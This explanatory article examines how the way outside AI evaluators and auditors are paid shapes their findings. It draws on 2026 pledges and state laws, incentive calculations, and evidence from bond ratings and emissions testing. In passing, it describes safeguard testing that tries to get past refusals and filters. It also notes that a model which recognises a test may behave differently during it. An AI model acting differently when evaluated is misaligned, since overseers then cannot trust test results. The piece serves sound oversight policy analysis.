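# How the Funding of AI Auditors and Evaluators Shapes What They Find

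## What AI auditors do and who pays them now

AI auditors and evaluators are outside organizations that test AI models or check the safety practices of the companies that build them. They include nonprofits, consulting firms, security companies and government institutes. Developers cite the results when they release a model, and in 2026 several US states passed laws on who may do the testing. The company being evaluated currently generally chooses its evaluator and often pays for the evaluation, as Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues report in *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (2026). Who pays can affect what an evaluator looks for, what it leaves out and how it words its findings.

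People in the field use the terms "evaluator" and "auditor" in different ways. Broadly, an evaluator is any outside body that tests an AI model or checks the safety practices of the company that builds it (the developer). "Auditor" fits best when the work is checking against a standard. State laws have added another term, independent verification organization (IVO), for an outside evaluator licensed or designated under a public scheme.

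### The work itself

The most familiar job is capability testing, which measures what a model can do when someone tries hard to get the most out of it. The evaluator writes a set of tasks, such as finding a flaw in a piece of software, gives the model the tools a skilled user would have, runs each task many times and scores the results. A high score is fairly strong evidence that the model has the ability, but a low score is weaker evidence that it doesn't, because a better prompt or a longer run might have brought the ability out. Much of the cost of a good capability test goes into ruling out that possibility.

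A safeguard test measures how well the developer's protections hold up. Developers train models to refuse dangerous requests and add filters and monitors. The evaluator tries to get past these protections and reports how much effort it took.

Other evaluators review documents and arguments. Some developers publish risk reports arguing that their models are unlikely to cause serious harm. A reviewer asks for the evidence behind the argument and points out where the conclusion does not follow. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) mentions several such reviews of the company's reports by METR, a nonprofit evaluator that relies on donations. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) proposes a similar design, in which the evaluator tries to verify or falsify particular safety claims by the developer.

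The broadest job is auditing a whole company. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) describes this as using deep access to non-public information to verify a developer's safety and security claims and assess its systems and practices against relevant standards. ("Frontier" usually means the most capable models, which Brundage and colleagues take to be those no more than a year behind the best.) Such an audit would cover deliberate misuse, unintended model behaviour, theft of models or data, and wider social effects such as addiction to AI. It would also cover what testing a released model can't show, such as how the company uses its models internally and how its managers decide what is safe enough.

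Audits also differ in how much the auditor has to trust the company. Brundage and colleagues grade them on four AI Assurance Levels. At the lower levels, the auditor relies on what the company provides and can mainly assess the properties of one system. At the highest, the auditor could rule out material deception by the company. The researchers place the best current practice at level one, recommend level two as a near-term goal for the leading developers, and consider levels three and four not yet feasible. Several of them work for evaluators, including METR and Apollo Research, and would benefit from demand for deeper audits, but they are acknowledging a limit of their own field, since no audit a company can buy today could rule out a determined cover-up.

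### How it differs from a developer's own testing

Developers run most of these kinds of tests themselves, and in some ways they are better placed to do so because their staff can examine early versions of a model during training, read internal logs and repeat a test that gave an odd result. Outsiders have usually had much less access. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) reports that, until recently, evaluators often saw only the final version of a model, shortly before its public release. By then the company may have used the model internally for a long time. Testing the finished model also reveals little about the company's monitoring and procedures, and a model that recognizes a test may behave differently during it.

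Kalkar and colleagues add that developers have restricted access to model details and set very short deadlines. Brundage and colleagues say the contracts are mostly custom and outsiders rarely see their terms. They conclude that developers can substantially influence an assessment's timing, scope and publication.

An outside auditor, unlike the developer, can judge a model without profiting from its release. A developer reports its tests and their results in a system card, a document it publishes with the model. Readers can seldom tell whether the company softened or withheld a bad result.

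In September 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI promised to narrow the gap by admitting embedded evaluators, who work inside the developer with access close to an employee's. By 15 October Anthropic had started giving a METR team this access and was also working with SecureBio and with the consulting firm Accenture, which it pays. OpenAI signed agreements with four assessors on 16 November, including METR and Apollo Research. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, praised the choice of partners but judged that the agreements fell short of the employee-level access that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised. More access makes better findings possible, but it also gives the evaluator more to lose if the developer withdraws it.

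### The four parts of a funding arrangement

A funding arrangement has four parts: who pays, who picks the evaluator, what the payment depends on, and who controls publication. Knowing who pays is not enough to judge how much influence the payer has. Suppose a developer pays $500,000 for a test of its new model. If the developer chose the evaluator from several bidders, can hire a different one next year, and may keep the report private, the evaluator has good reason to please it. If a public body instead assigned the evaluator, fixed the fee beforehand, and will publish the report whatever the outcome, the developer has far less influence, even though it pays the same amount.

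*Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues, 2026) provides some evidence that control matters separately from participation. It counts an evaluation as independent only if the evaluators can use their own judgement on methods and interpretation and can communicate their findings without undue influence from the developer or whoever supplies the infrastructure. The evaluators must also be able to run and repeat the tests, and to continue evaluating over time.

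Adan and colleagues applied this to twelve African evaluation projects from 2022 to 2025, asking who decided what to test and how, and who controlled the computing, data, funding and model access. Projects that controlled the design but not the resources reached partial independence at most. The same division appeared in 2025, when several countries' AI safety institutes jointly tested AI agents. Kenyan researchers wrote tasks on fraud, phishing and impersonation, while Singapore and the United Kingdom led the exercise and its main testing. There is no record of Kenya running a model. The sample of twelve projects is small and known through documents, and most of the projects concern resource shortages more than pressure from a paying client. Still, they show how an evaluator can receive full credit in a report and have little say over what the report covers.

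Developers have their own definitions of independence. Anthropic's requires evaluators to hold no equity in the company they examine and not to depend on it financially or operationally. A strict reading of the second condition would exclude a firm that earned most of its income from fees from the developer it examines.

Money for evaluation comes from five sources:

- In a client-paid arrangement, the audited company picks the evaluator and pays the fee.
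- A common fund collects money from many companies and pays it out through a body that assigns the evaluators.
- Public budgets pay for government institutes that test models, or for outside experts whom a government hires.
- Charitable grants from foundations and individual donors support nonprofit evaluators.
- Pay-per-finding raises the payment with the number or value of the faults reported, as when a company posts a bounty for the first person to report a fault of a stated kind.

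Many evaluators have more than one source of support. A nonprofit with a charitable grant may also need non-cash support from the developer, such as free computing or access to a model before release.

### What system cards reveal about the money

*Who Funds Frontier AI Evaluations?*, a 2026 mapping study, counts who tests frontier models and with whose support. It linked every evaluation cited in 75 public system cards to the organization behind it, then looked for that organization's funders. Of the 519 evaluations, 68% were internal to the developers, which leaves about 166 from other organizations, or a little over two per card.

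The same outside evaluators appear in the model cards of several developers, and some of them receive money from developers whose models they help to evaluate. The rest of the funding comes from a small set of recurring philanthropic, corporate and government sources, and it is significantly more concentrated than chance allocation would produce. Two evaluators that depend on the same foundation may share its views on which risks deserve attention, even if neither has taken money from the developer, so their agreement may not be independent confirmation.

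The study covers only funding that evaluators or funders disclose, so the number of evaluators it found with developer money is a minimum. Developers also write their own system cards and can omit outside tests from them. The count of evaluations does not measure effort, because an afternoon's run of a standard question set and a two-month investigation each count as one.

Even a complete list of an auditor's funders would leave out most of the terms of the funding. A developer on the list might have made an unrestricted gift five years ago, or it might have a contract up for renewal next month. Someone deciding how far to trust a report needs to know which, and whether the developer could have stopped its publication.

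### What rules and pledges say about hiring and paying

The broadest pledge is the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which President Trump signed on 29 September 2026 with representatives of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and xAI, though December reports list SpaceX in xAI's place. "Super intelligence" is the president's preferred term for AI in general, as Hiscott and Hendrycks explain in *AISN #83* (2026).

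*Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes the Accord's four layers. Each company should have internal controls on its models, an internal team that checks those controls, an independent external auditor or evaluator that assesses whether the controls work, and an independent board committee that receives the reports. The Accord creates no new regulatory requirements. Trump called it morally binding and said AI firms should police themselves.

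The companies agreed to deadlines on 3 December. According to a White House statement quoted in The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, they agreed to "hire an external auditor" by 31 December 2026 and to have minimum internal standards for their controls in place by 31 January 2027. They could therefore hire auditors up to a month before adopting the standards that those auditors might be expected to check. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*, adds that the pledges remain voluntary and that the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work. The pledge leaves each company to choose its auditor and, since the statement names no other payer, to pay for the audit.

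Legislation covers who may audit in more detail than who pays. Kalkar and colleagues reviewed the US laws and bills as of October 2026, and none of the provisions they list assigns a particular auditor to a developer or creates a fund to pay for audits.

| Rule or pledge | Standing | Outside audit required? | Who picks the auditor | Who pays |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| White House Accord | Signed; voluntary | Pledged | The company | The company, by implication |
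| Illinois SB 315 | Law; audits from 2028 | Yes, every year, for large frontier developers | The developer | The developer, by implication |
| California SB 813 | Law; IVOs need designation by 2028 | No | The company, if it wants an audit | Unspecified |
| California AB 1405 | Law; auditors must register by 2029 | No | The company, if it wants an audit | Unspecified |
| Connecticut HB 5222 | Law; pilot scheme | No | The state approves up to five IVOs | Unspecified |
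| Great American AI Act | Federal discussion draft (as of October 2026) | Yes, twice a year | A federal office licenses the IVOs | Unspecified |
| FRONTIER AI Act | Federal bill (as of October 2026) | Yes, twice a year, for very large developers | The Commerce Department licenses the IVOs | Unspecified |
| EU AI Act | Law | Developers largely assess themselves | Not applicable | Not applicable |

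Illinois has the strongest mandate. Its law, which the governor signed in July 2026, requires large developers to hire an independent third party each year to audit their compliance (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*). Each company therefore hires its own auditor. The audit requirement takes effect on 1 January 2028, a year after the rest of the act (Latham & Watkins, *Illinois Joins Growing State Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI*).

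Auditors in Illinois must be "competent" and "financially independent" of the frontier companies, according to Kalkar and colleagues. An auditor paid by a developer is not financially independent of it in the everyday sense, so the phrase presumably refers to shareholdings and other business ties. Anyone contracting under the act should check its wording. The act does cover the fourth part of the funding arrangement, as LegiScan's *IL SB0315* lists requirements on access, reporting and the publication of audit results.

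California has focused on the quality of evaluators. Under SB 813, an organization can become a designated IVO by showing the state's Government Operations Agency that it has expertise, independence and documented methods. Developers don't have to use one. AB 1405 adds a public registry of AI auditors. Johnson (2026), in *'Evaluators' are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure*, describes evaluators as auditing "on behalf of the companies that create them", and neither law changes that relationship. The governor also asked experts to recommend in November whether to require embedded evaluators at the most powerful developers and whether to define an adequate audit.

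Connecticut's pilot offers companies whose systems pass verification an unusual reward, "evidentiary support" in civil cases, which may be valuable to a company that expects lawsuits. Since participation is voluntary, the companies that take part will tend to be those that expect to pass, and they would find a lenient IVO more attractive. The state limits that risk by approving no more than five IVOs. Virginia has only commissioned a study of IVOs, and an Ohio bill would create a voluntary licence that the state could revoke if the holder lost its independence.

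The two federal proposals in the table also rely on licensing. Licensing determines who may audit, but a developer could still choose the most lenient licensee unless another rule assigned one. Neither proposal had become law by October 2026, when Kalkar and colleagues listed the Great American AI Act as a discussion draft released in June and the FRONTIER AI Act as a bill introduced in Congress in July.

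Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) groups parts of the EU AI Act with earlier transparency laws in California and New York. Under these laws, developers generally identify and manage their own risks and disclose how they do it. Where developers do the assessing themselves, no one hires an outside auditor.

Auditors have complained about the gaps. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, raises the question "Who audits the AI auditors?" and finds a "giant loophole" in the Accord. A commentary by a working auditor, Federal News Network's *I audit tech companies for a living* (2026), warns that careless competitors can undercut those who do the work properly. Both authors have a commercial interest. Schellman, the firm Desai heads, sells accredited AI assurance, and strict entry rules would protect established firms from cheaper rivals. The point about price still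 holds. If the buyer is also the subject of the audit, and nobody checks the auditor's work, a thorough auditor costs the buyer more and reports more problems.

### Three ways the money can distort a report

Most critics of client-paid audits are worried about underreporting, which means leaving out or softening real faults because a bad report would hurt the evaluator. The evaluator may lose next year's contract, or it may lose early access to the next model, which gives even an evaluator that charges nothing a reason to underreport. An evaluator can underreport without lying, for example by moving an alarming result to an appendix or by describing a safeguard that failed in one trial out of five as "mostly effective".

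Overreporting, the opposite problem, means reporting false, trivial or duplicate faults because reports earn rewards. A tester who is paid $1,000 for each way around a safeguard may submit the same trick in twenty wordings, and the developer's staff must read all twenty to find out that there is only one fault to repair.

The third failure is neglecting hard questions, those that are expensive or slow to investigate or likely to end without a clear answer. One example is whether a model behaves dangerously once in a million uses. An evaluator with a fixed fee and a two-week deadline will test what it can settle in two weeks, and a tester working for bounties will look where faults are plentiful. Neglect is harder to detect than the other two failures because a report can be accurate and complete about the tests that were run, and readers have no easy way to notice the ones that weren't.

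## Working out what a payment rule rewards

Before signing a contract, a payer can estimate when each of these failures would become profitable for the evaluator by comparing what the evaluator would earn by doing the job honestly with what it would earn by failing in that way. The dollar amounts, hours and percentages in the worked examples below are illustrative, and anyone using the method should substitute their own.

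### Hiding a fault to keep a client

Suppose an evaluator finds a serious fault in a model, and the developer that hired it would rather not see the fault in the report. Let L be the profit the evaluator expects to lose by delivering the bad report, q the chance that someone discovers the fault if the evaluator hides it, and P the penalty the evaluator would then suffer. Honest reporting pays only if

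q × P > L

Suppose the evaluator makes $150,000 a year from this developer and expects to keep it as a client for four more years, so $600,000 is at stake. If a bad report raises the chance of losing the client by 40 percentage points, from 10% to 50%, then L is 40% of $600,000, or $240,000. The penalty needed to outweigh that loss depends on how likely discovery is.

| Chance of discovery (q) | Penalty must exceed (illustrative) |
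|---|---|
| 5% | $4.8 million |
| 10% | $2.4 million |
| 20% | $1.2 million |
| 50% | $480,000 |

If q is 5%, the penalty has to be 32 times the yearly profit from the client. Repeating some of the tests could bring q nearer to 20%. In an experiment in Gujarat, India, for example, independent teams rechecked about 20% of pollution audits. But q is lower than the share rechecked, because a second test can also miss the fault. If rechecks cover 20% of the work and catch three in four hidden faults, q is 15% and the penalty must exceed $1.6 million.

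The 40-point figure is invented, but companies do become more likely to switch financial auditors after a critical report, according to studies cited in *Conflicts of Interest and the Case of Auditor Independence* (Moore, Tetlock and colleagues, 2006). AI evaluators may have more to lose from a switch, because their work depends on what Kalkar and colleagues call the goodwill of a small group of companies, and a lost client is hard to replace. The first-year discounts that some auditors offer to win clients can also raise L, because more of the auditor's profit then comes from later years, which a bad report would put at risk.

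The risk of losing access to future models, which Brundage and colleagues also raise, counts towards L even when the evaluator charges nothing. A nonprofit could estimate this part of L by asking how much grant money it would lose if it could no longer test new models before release.

P includes fines and lawsuits, but for many evaluators the largest part would be lost business. An evaluator with five clients like the one above expects $3 million in profit over four years. If discovery would put it out of business, the threat of losing that profit is enough to make honesty more profitable once q exceeds 8%. An evaluator with only that one client has $600,000 to lose, so q would have to exceed 40%. Some accounting researchers have argued on similar grounds that large audit firms should resist pressure better than small ones. Moore and colleagues found the evidence inconclusive and note that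 a partner's career may depend on a single account even when the firm's survival does not. The partner would also lose that account immediately, whereas the firm might not pay the penalty until years later.

One way to raise P is to make the evaluator's position worth keeping. In *Law Enforcement, Malfeasance, and the Compensation of Enforcers*, Becker and Stigler (1974) proposed paying law enforcers more and monitoring their performance. In their model, a government sets an enforcer's pay over two periods, knowing the value of a bribe and the chance of catching an enforcer who takes it. High future wages give the enforcer something to lose, and the government can recover the cost by charging an entrance fee for the job. Similarly, evaluators could hold a profitable licence that they forfeit if they hide a fault.

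An evaluator with $500,000 in assets can't pay a $4.8 million fine, so it risks at most $500,000 plus whatever future business it would lose. More checking will therefore usually deter a small evaluator better than a larger fine.

A larger penalty can also lead to less checking. *AI Alignment via Incentives and Correction* (2026) derives this result, which economists call the "paradox of penalties", for one AI model that audits the work of another. Checking costs money, so an inspector who can choose how often to check will do so only as often as needed to deter cheating. In the example above, a penalty of $1.2 million needs a 20% chance of discovery. If the penalty doubles, a 10% chance is enough, and the inspector will check less until the chance falls to that level. How often the other side cheats then depends on the inspector's costs and rewards, not on the size of the penalty. In laboratory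 experiments cited in the paper, inspection did fall when penalties rose, although offenders responded to penalties more than the theory predicts. A payer can avoid much of the problem by fixing the rate of rechecks in the contract before testing begins.

### Sending reports that are probably wrong

Payment for findings changes the calculation. Let a be the chance that the payer accepts a report, b the reward and c the cost of writing it. A doubtful report is worth sending whenever

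a × b > c

If a report costs $50 to write and has a 5% chance of earning a $5,000 reward, the tester makes an average profit of $200 per report, even though the payer rejects 19 out of 20. Sending more reports remains profitable on average until the chance of acceptance falls to 1%. The payer also has to read them. If each report takes an hour of an engineer's time, at $100 an hour, the payer spends an average of $2,000 on reading for every report it accepts at the 5% rate.

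A charge for rejected reports can stop this. At a 5% chance of acceptance, the tester pays the charge 95% of the time, so it must be a little over $210 to cancel the $200 gain. A careful tester whose reports have an 80% chance of acceptance would pay only $42 per report on average and earn $4,000. If an AI model can draft the report for $5, a tester who faces no charge can profit from reports with even a 0.2% chance of acceptance. The charge needed to deter reports with a 5% chance rises only to about $260.

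The drawback is that the charge depends on whether the payer accepts a report, not on whether it is true. A tester who finds a real fault that is hard to reproduce may keep quiet to avoid the charge, and a developer that judges reports on its own model would make money by rejecting them. Research has not settled how these drawbacks compare with the benefits. *Bug Bounty Programs in the AI Era* (2026) models how rules against spam affect the profit of a company offering bounties, but the model contains no low-quality reports, so it can't measure the benefit of deterring them.

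Economists have debated both the reward and the charge since the 1970s. Becker and Stigler suggested letting private enforcers find offenders, take them to court and keep the fines. An enforcer who lost would pay the defendant's legal costs, much as the tester above pays for a rejected report. The idea appealed partly because an enforcer who keeps the whole fine has no reason to accept a smaller bribe.

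Landes and Posner (1974), in *The Private Enforcement of Law*, replied that such a system would produce too much enforcement. Suppose an offence does $100 of harm. The state could catch every offender and fine each one $100, or catch 1% of them and fine each $10,000. Offenders pay $100 on average either way, but the second policy needs far less policing. If private enforcers keep the fines, however, each catch is worth $10,000 to them. They will hire more investigators until the extra effort no longer pays, raising the chance of being caught well above 1% and eroding the savings on policing that the high fine was meant to provide.

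If the state paid enforcers less than the full fine, they would again be tempted to take bribes. With a $10,000 fine and a $1,000 reward, for example, both the enforcer and the offender gain from any secret payment between those amounts. AI testing has a similar gap when a fault would earn a tester $5,000 from an outside funder but would cost the developer $240,000 in lost sales if it became public. A developer that runs its own bounty and controls publication can pay the reward and require confidentiality, so it doesn't need a secret deal.

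Landes and Posner also considered enforcers who create their own cases by inventing an offence, accusing an innocent person, encouraging someone to break the law, or waiting for an attempted crime to become a completed one that carries a larger fine. They doubted that these abuses would be more common among private enforcers than public ones. Public enforcers commit them too, and convicting an innocent person is usually expensive because evidence is easier to find for a true claim than for a false one. The argument about expense is much weaker for AI bounties, where a false claim may cost $50 to write and the developer has to disprove it.

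Two of their other points apply more directly. When the right to a case goes to whoever claims it first, people have a reason to file weak claims early, and anyone who investigates carefully risks losing the case to a faster rival. A bounty for the first report of a fault creates the same incentives. Private enforcers would also pursue every profitable violation, whereas public officials can overlook trivial breaches of rules written too broadly. If a developer's usage policy forbids all medical advice, a tester paid by bounty has good reason to report a model that recommends drinking water on a hot day.

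The number of findings also doesn't show how good the search was. Buechel and Muehlheusser (2016), in *Black Sheep or Scapegoats*, model an authority that sees only how many offences its monitoring agent reports, and strict and lax monitoring can produce the same number. A lax agent who catches 10% of 100 offences reports ten. If stricter monitoring deters 80 of those offences and catches half of the remaining 20, the agent still reports ten. Similarly, a report listing ten faults could come from a careless search of a bad model or a thorough search of a good one.

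### Flat fees and hard cases

A flat fee removes the reason to pad a report with doubtful findings, but it rewards finishing cheaply. If the fee is $60,000 and each hour of work costs the evaluator $150, a 200-hour evaluation leaves a profit of $30,000 and a 300-hour one leaves $15,000. Unless the payer can tell the two evaluations apart, the evaluator gives up $15,000 by working the extra 100 hours. An evaluator who cuts hours will probably drop the hard questions first.

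Paying for each finding does not bring those questions back. Suppose a ten-hour search for an easy fault succeeds half the time and the reward is $5,000. The tester earns $2,500 on average, or $250 an hour. A hard case, such as a dangerous behaviour that appears only in rare conditions, might take 400 hours with a 10% chance of success. At the same reward, the tester would average $1.25 an hour. The reward would have to be $1 million to match the hourly rate for the easy fault, and nine testers out of ten would still receive nothing for ten weeks of full-time work. Most people would want extra pay for taking that risk.

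The payer could instead spend $100,000 on 400 hours of searching at $250 an hour. This costs the same on average as a 10% chance of paying $1 million. Unlike a bounty, it also pays for a careful search that finds nothing, which can be valuable evidence that a model is safe. But the payer must be able to check that the evaluator spent the hours well.

*Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (Holmstrom and Milgrom, 1991) sets out the general theory behind this problem. In its model, a worker has several tasks, some easier to measure than others, and receives a fixed amount plus a bonus for each measured result. How hard the work is for the worker depends on the total attention given to all the tasks. If one task earns a bonus and another doesn't because nobody can measure it, the worker gains by moving attention to the first, and a bigger bonus makes the shift larger. The case for a bonus on any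 one task therefore weakens as the other tasks become harder to measure, and the best contract may be a fixed wage even when good measures exist for some of the work.

Their example is the argument over paying teachers according to students' test scores. Critics feared that teachers would drill basic skills and neglect curiosity and creative thinking, which the tests didn't measure. Similarly, someone paying for an AI evaluation can easily count successful attacks on a model's safeguards, but will find it much harder to judge whether the evaluator thought hard about an unfamiliar danger.

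A fixed wage works in the theory because the worker is willing to do a reasonable amount without a bonus. That is more plausible for a salaried researcher than for a firm that keeps whatever it doesn't spend. Holmstrom and Milgrom also suggest splitting the work into two jobs, one with strong bonuses for the easily measured tasks and another with a fixed wage for the rest. In AI testing, outside testers could compete for bounties on common faults while a salaried team investigated the hard cases. Under the theory, limits on outside work should also be stricter for people whose main job is hard to measure, so the payer might forbid the salaried team to collect bounties.

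Bova, Di Stefano and Han (2023), in *Both eyes open*, looked for a payment rule that would make high-quality regulation profitable. They modelled a market in which a government pays private regulators to oversee AI companies. Each regulator decides whether to invest in good tools and staff, and the companies see that decision before choosing how careful to be. A flat payment doesn't change the regulators' decision if the government can't see their quality, because good and bad regulators receive the same amount and the bad ones still have lower costs.

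Paying regulators only when they catch unsafe behaviour also fails. A good regulator is likely to catch unsafe companies, so the companies it oversees behave safely. It then has nothing to catch and no income to cover its costs. Bova and colleagues found that it works better to pay regulators unless they miss unsafe behaviour they should have detected. Under this rule, a good regulator still earns money when the companies it oversees are safe. The rule depends on companies being able to tell good regulators from bad ones and on the government finding out about missed faults. These conditions may not hold in practice. Finding out about missed faults requires someone to check the evaluators, as does penalising them for hiding faults.

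### What the arithmetic leaves out

The comparison of q × P with L assumes that the evaluator knows it is hiding something. Moore and colleagues argue that most auditors who slant their conclusions do so unknowingly. People tend to accept evidence for the conclusion they want and to look harder for problems with evidence against it. An AI evaluator might rerun a test that gave an alarming result but accept a reassuring result without rerunning the test. Even if each decision to rerun a test is reasonable, the report will still favour the client.

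The way audits usually work may make this worse. People are more willing to approve someone else's biased proposal than to make one themselves, and an auditor who reviews a company's own account mostly approves or rejects what the company has written. An evaluator that comments on a developer's risk report is in the same position, while one that runs its own tests first is less exposed to this bias. Moore and colleagues also describe how small concessions can build up. In the first year the auditor lets a borderline practice pass, and in the second it accepts something slightly worse, partly to justify the earlier decision. By the fourth year the auditor and the client may be covering up together.

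An evaluator that believes its own report doesn't expect a penalty, so a higher P has little effect on it. But the wish to keep the client can still influence its judgement. Lowering L should therefore help with both deliberate and unconscious bias, while raising P mainly deters the deliberate kind. *Conflict of interest and the intrusion of bias* (Moore, Tanlu and Bazerman, 2010) reports experiments in which affiliation with an interested party influenced people's judgements even when they had clear incentives to be objective. Their private judgements matched their public ones, which suggests they believed what they said.

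One remedy in the 2006 article reduces L directly. The client would hire an audit firm for a fixed period, perhaps five years, without the power to fire it, and would then have to change firms. An auditor that cannot lose the contract early or renew it has much less reason to please the client. Studies of whether compulsory changes of audit firm improve audits have had mixed results, and the article found only indirect evidence that the power to hire and fire lowers audit quality. The article also cautions against relying on disclosure, since professionals may feel freer to give biased advice once they have declared a conflict of interest. For AI audits, Brundage and colleagues see a risk of both conscious and unconscious bias when the audited company pays, but they recommend no particular payment model because there is so little evidence on the alternatives.

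Professional pride lowers the penalty needed. Many evaluators would report a serious fault even if they lost the client, and the formula can allow for this by subtracting a sum from L. An evaluator that would give up $100,000 rather than hide a fault has an effective L of $140,000, so at a 20% chance of discovery the penalty need only exceed $700,000. A payer should be careful about relying on this when the developer picks the evaluator, because a developer with ten to choose from can get a favorable report without anyone lying, by hiring the one whose honest methods are the most lenient.

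The arithmetic also describes one evaluator at a time, and the effects on a whole market are harder to predict. *The AI Evaluation Ecosystem* (2026) simulates what happens when evaluators depend on revenue from the companies they evaluate. Market concentration rose slightly when the simulated participants followed simple rules, though the result was statistically weak. It fell when language models played the participants, but that version was run only twice.

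Honest mistakes are a more immediate problem for anyone setting a penalty. A good evaluator will sometimes miss a fault, and an outsider may be unable to tell a miss from a cover-up. In the first example, q × P has to be at least $240,000. If an honest evaluator has a 10% chance of missing a serious fault and the penalty also applies to misses, it expects to lose at least $24,000 per evaluation. To protect itself, it may raise its fee, turn down the hardest work or report every doubtful result as a fault. A contract can reduce this expected loss by limiting the penalty to things the evaluator controls, such as leaving out a result it obtained or skipping a test it promised to run.

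## When the audited company chooses and pays

In a client-paid arrangement, the company being audited is also the customer. It can favour a lenient evaluator when it picks one, sets the scope, negotiates the price and decides whether to renew the contract, without ever asking for a false finding. Factories in Gujarat hired their pollution auditors this way before the experiment there. Bond issuers hire credit rating agencies, and car owners choose where to have their emissions tested. Ratings and emissions tests have produced particularly useful evidence because researchers could compare raters and testers under different amounts of pressure to please the customer.

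### How lenience gets into a report

A company that can choose its evaluator can shop for a favourable opinion. Suppose ten honest evaluators use different methods, and each would report favourably on a safe model 90% of the time and on a dangerous model 20% of the time. (These figures, like the others in this part, are illustrative.) If a public body picks one of the ten at random and that evaluator reports favourably, a reader who began with even odds should now think the model is 82% likely to be safe. If the developer can instead consult all ten in private and publish only the report it likes best, it will get at least one favourable report on a dangerous model 89% of the time. A favourable report then raises the reader's estimate that the model is safe from 50% to just 53%.

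The example assumes that the ten evaluators make their mistakes independently. Real evaluators share many methods, so a developer would gain less from shopping around than in the example. But it doesn't need to commission ten reports. It can read what each evaluator has published about other companies, or ask for proposals and see who plans the gentlest tests.

Once hired, an evaluator is under pressure to please the client, since an unfavourable report may lose it future contracts. Even if it resists that pressure, the scope of the work can protect the client. Desai describes an evaluator that accepts a narrow scope, does the tests and issues a favourable report, which customers then mistake for an endorsement of the whole system. For example, an evaluator may correctly report that a chatbot refuses to help build weapons, while nobody has tested what the same model does when it runs software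 on its own. Adding the second test would mean a higher bill for the developer and a greater chance of unfavourable results.

Price competition can also remove the tests that matter most. Suppose an evaluator's work costs it $150 an hour and it needs 300 hours, or $45,000, to examine a model properly. A rival that does the job in 200 hours spends $30,000 and can profit by charging $40,000. The careful evaluator would lose $5,000 at that price. It can cut its hours, persuade the developer to pay more for a report that will probably identify more faults in its model, or leave the market. The auditor writing for Federal News Network wants rules to prevent this undercutting.

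### Bond ratings before and after issuers paid

A credit rating is an agency's graded opinion of how likely a borrower is to repay. Moody's began charging the companies that issue bonds in 1970. Its rival Standard & Poor's (S&P) kept charging investors until July 1974, when it also switched to issuers. For four years, the two agencies rated many of the same bonds while issuers paid Moody's and investors paid S&P.

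*Does It Matter Who Pays for Bond Ratings?* (Jiang, Stanford and Xie, 2011) compares Moody's and S&P's ratings of corporate bonds issued between 1971 and 1978. Before S&P switched to charging issuers, Moody's rated the same bonds higher than S&P did. After the switch, S&P's ratings rose until the difference disappeared. Moody's charged issuers throughout the period, so its ratings served as a benchmark for separating the effect of S&P's switch from general changes in the bond market, which would have affected both agencies.

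S&P's ratings rose by an average of about 20% of a rating category, equivalent to one bond in five moving up a full category. The higher ratings lowered issuers' interest rates by roughly a tenth of a percentage point. That saved an issuer about $51,000 a year in 1974, or over $222,000 in 2010 dollars, so issuers had good reason to care which agency was more generous.

Jiang and colleagues also found that the rise occurred only among bonds with higher expected rating fees or lower credit quality, where the agency had more to earn or the issuer had more to gain from a better rating. If S&P had decided to grade all bonds more generously, the other bonds' ratings should have risen too. The researchers add that studies of more recent ratings, by Xia and by He, Qian and Strahan, are consistent with their conclusion.

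But higher ratings can be accurate. *The impact of issuer-pay on corporate bond rating properties* (2014) examines the same switches and finds that agencies charging issuers became more accurate and timely at predicting default, relative to agencies charging investors. Their more optimistic ratings also predicted higher future profits. The proposed explanation is that a contract with the issuer gives the agency access to the issuer's unpublished information. If so, some of S&P's upgrades may have been justified.

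Both studies find that issuer-paid ratings were more optimistic, but they disagree about whether the optimism was justified. The evidence on defaults strongly supports the view that it was, because it compares ratings with what later happened. But better information alone doesn't easily explain why the increases were linked to expected fees, unless the issuers that paid more also had more good news to share. Agencies may have both learned more about their clients and given them the benefit of the doubt.

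The same trade-off could arise in AI, where evaluators badly need confidential information. A developer may share more with a firm it has hired than with a stranger. But METR, which relies on donations, also has close access at Anthropic. An evaluator can therefore negotiate an access agreement with the developer and get its funding elsewhere.

Removing the issuer's fee might also achieve less than its critics hope. In *Getting Rid of Issuer Pay Will Not Improve Credit Ratings*, Lucas (2023) accepts that there is ample evidence that issuers shop for ratings and that agencies inflate ratings to win their business. He argues that removing this incentive would not by itself make ratings accurate, but suggests that revenue from investors might. Similarly, an AI evaluator with no reason to please a developer still needs a reason to look hard for faults.

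The shift in S&P's ratings was a fifth of a category, too small to see in any single rating. Jiang and colleagues detected it because a second agency, with a different payer, had rated the same bonds on a similar scale. AI evaluators seldom run comparable tests on the same version of a model, so a bias of this size could go unnoticed for years.

### Licensed testers competing for drivers

Many US states require regular emissions tests for cars, and most leave the testing to licensed private businesses. In New York these include repair shops, petrol stations and car dealers. The state fixes the price, which was about $27 around New York City and $11 elsewhere during the period researchers studied. Since a station can't attract drivers with a lower price, it has to compete in other ways, and most drivers want their cars to pass.

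A station may have far more at stake than the test fee. *Customer-Driven Misconduct* (Bennett, Pierce and colleagues, 2013) gives the example of a 2006 Jeep Grand Cherokee, which cost over $2,200 a year to service and repair. At the typical gross margin of 50%, a shop that kept the owner as a customer would make about $1,100 a year. Failing a car can bring in some repair work at once, but the owner can have it retested elsewhere. The paper found that owners whose cars failed were 11% less likely to return to the same station the next year.

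Bennett and colleagues analysed 28 million tests at 11,423 stations from 2007 to 2010. They checked whether cars passed more often at stations with more rivals within 0.2 miles (about two city blocks). On average 93% of cars passed, and each additional rival raised the pass rate by at least 0.07 percentage points. Because only 7% of cars failed, that increase means about one in every 100 cars that should have failed passed instead. The result held when the researchers accounted for each car's make, model, age and mileage and for the neighbourhood.

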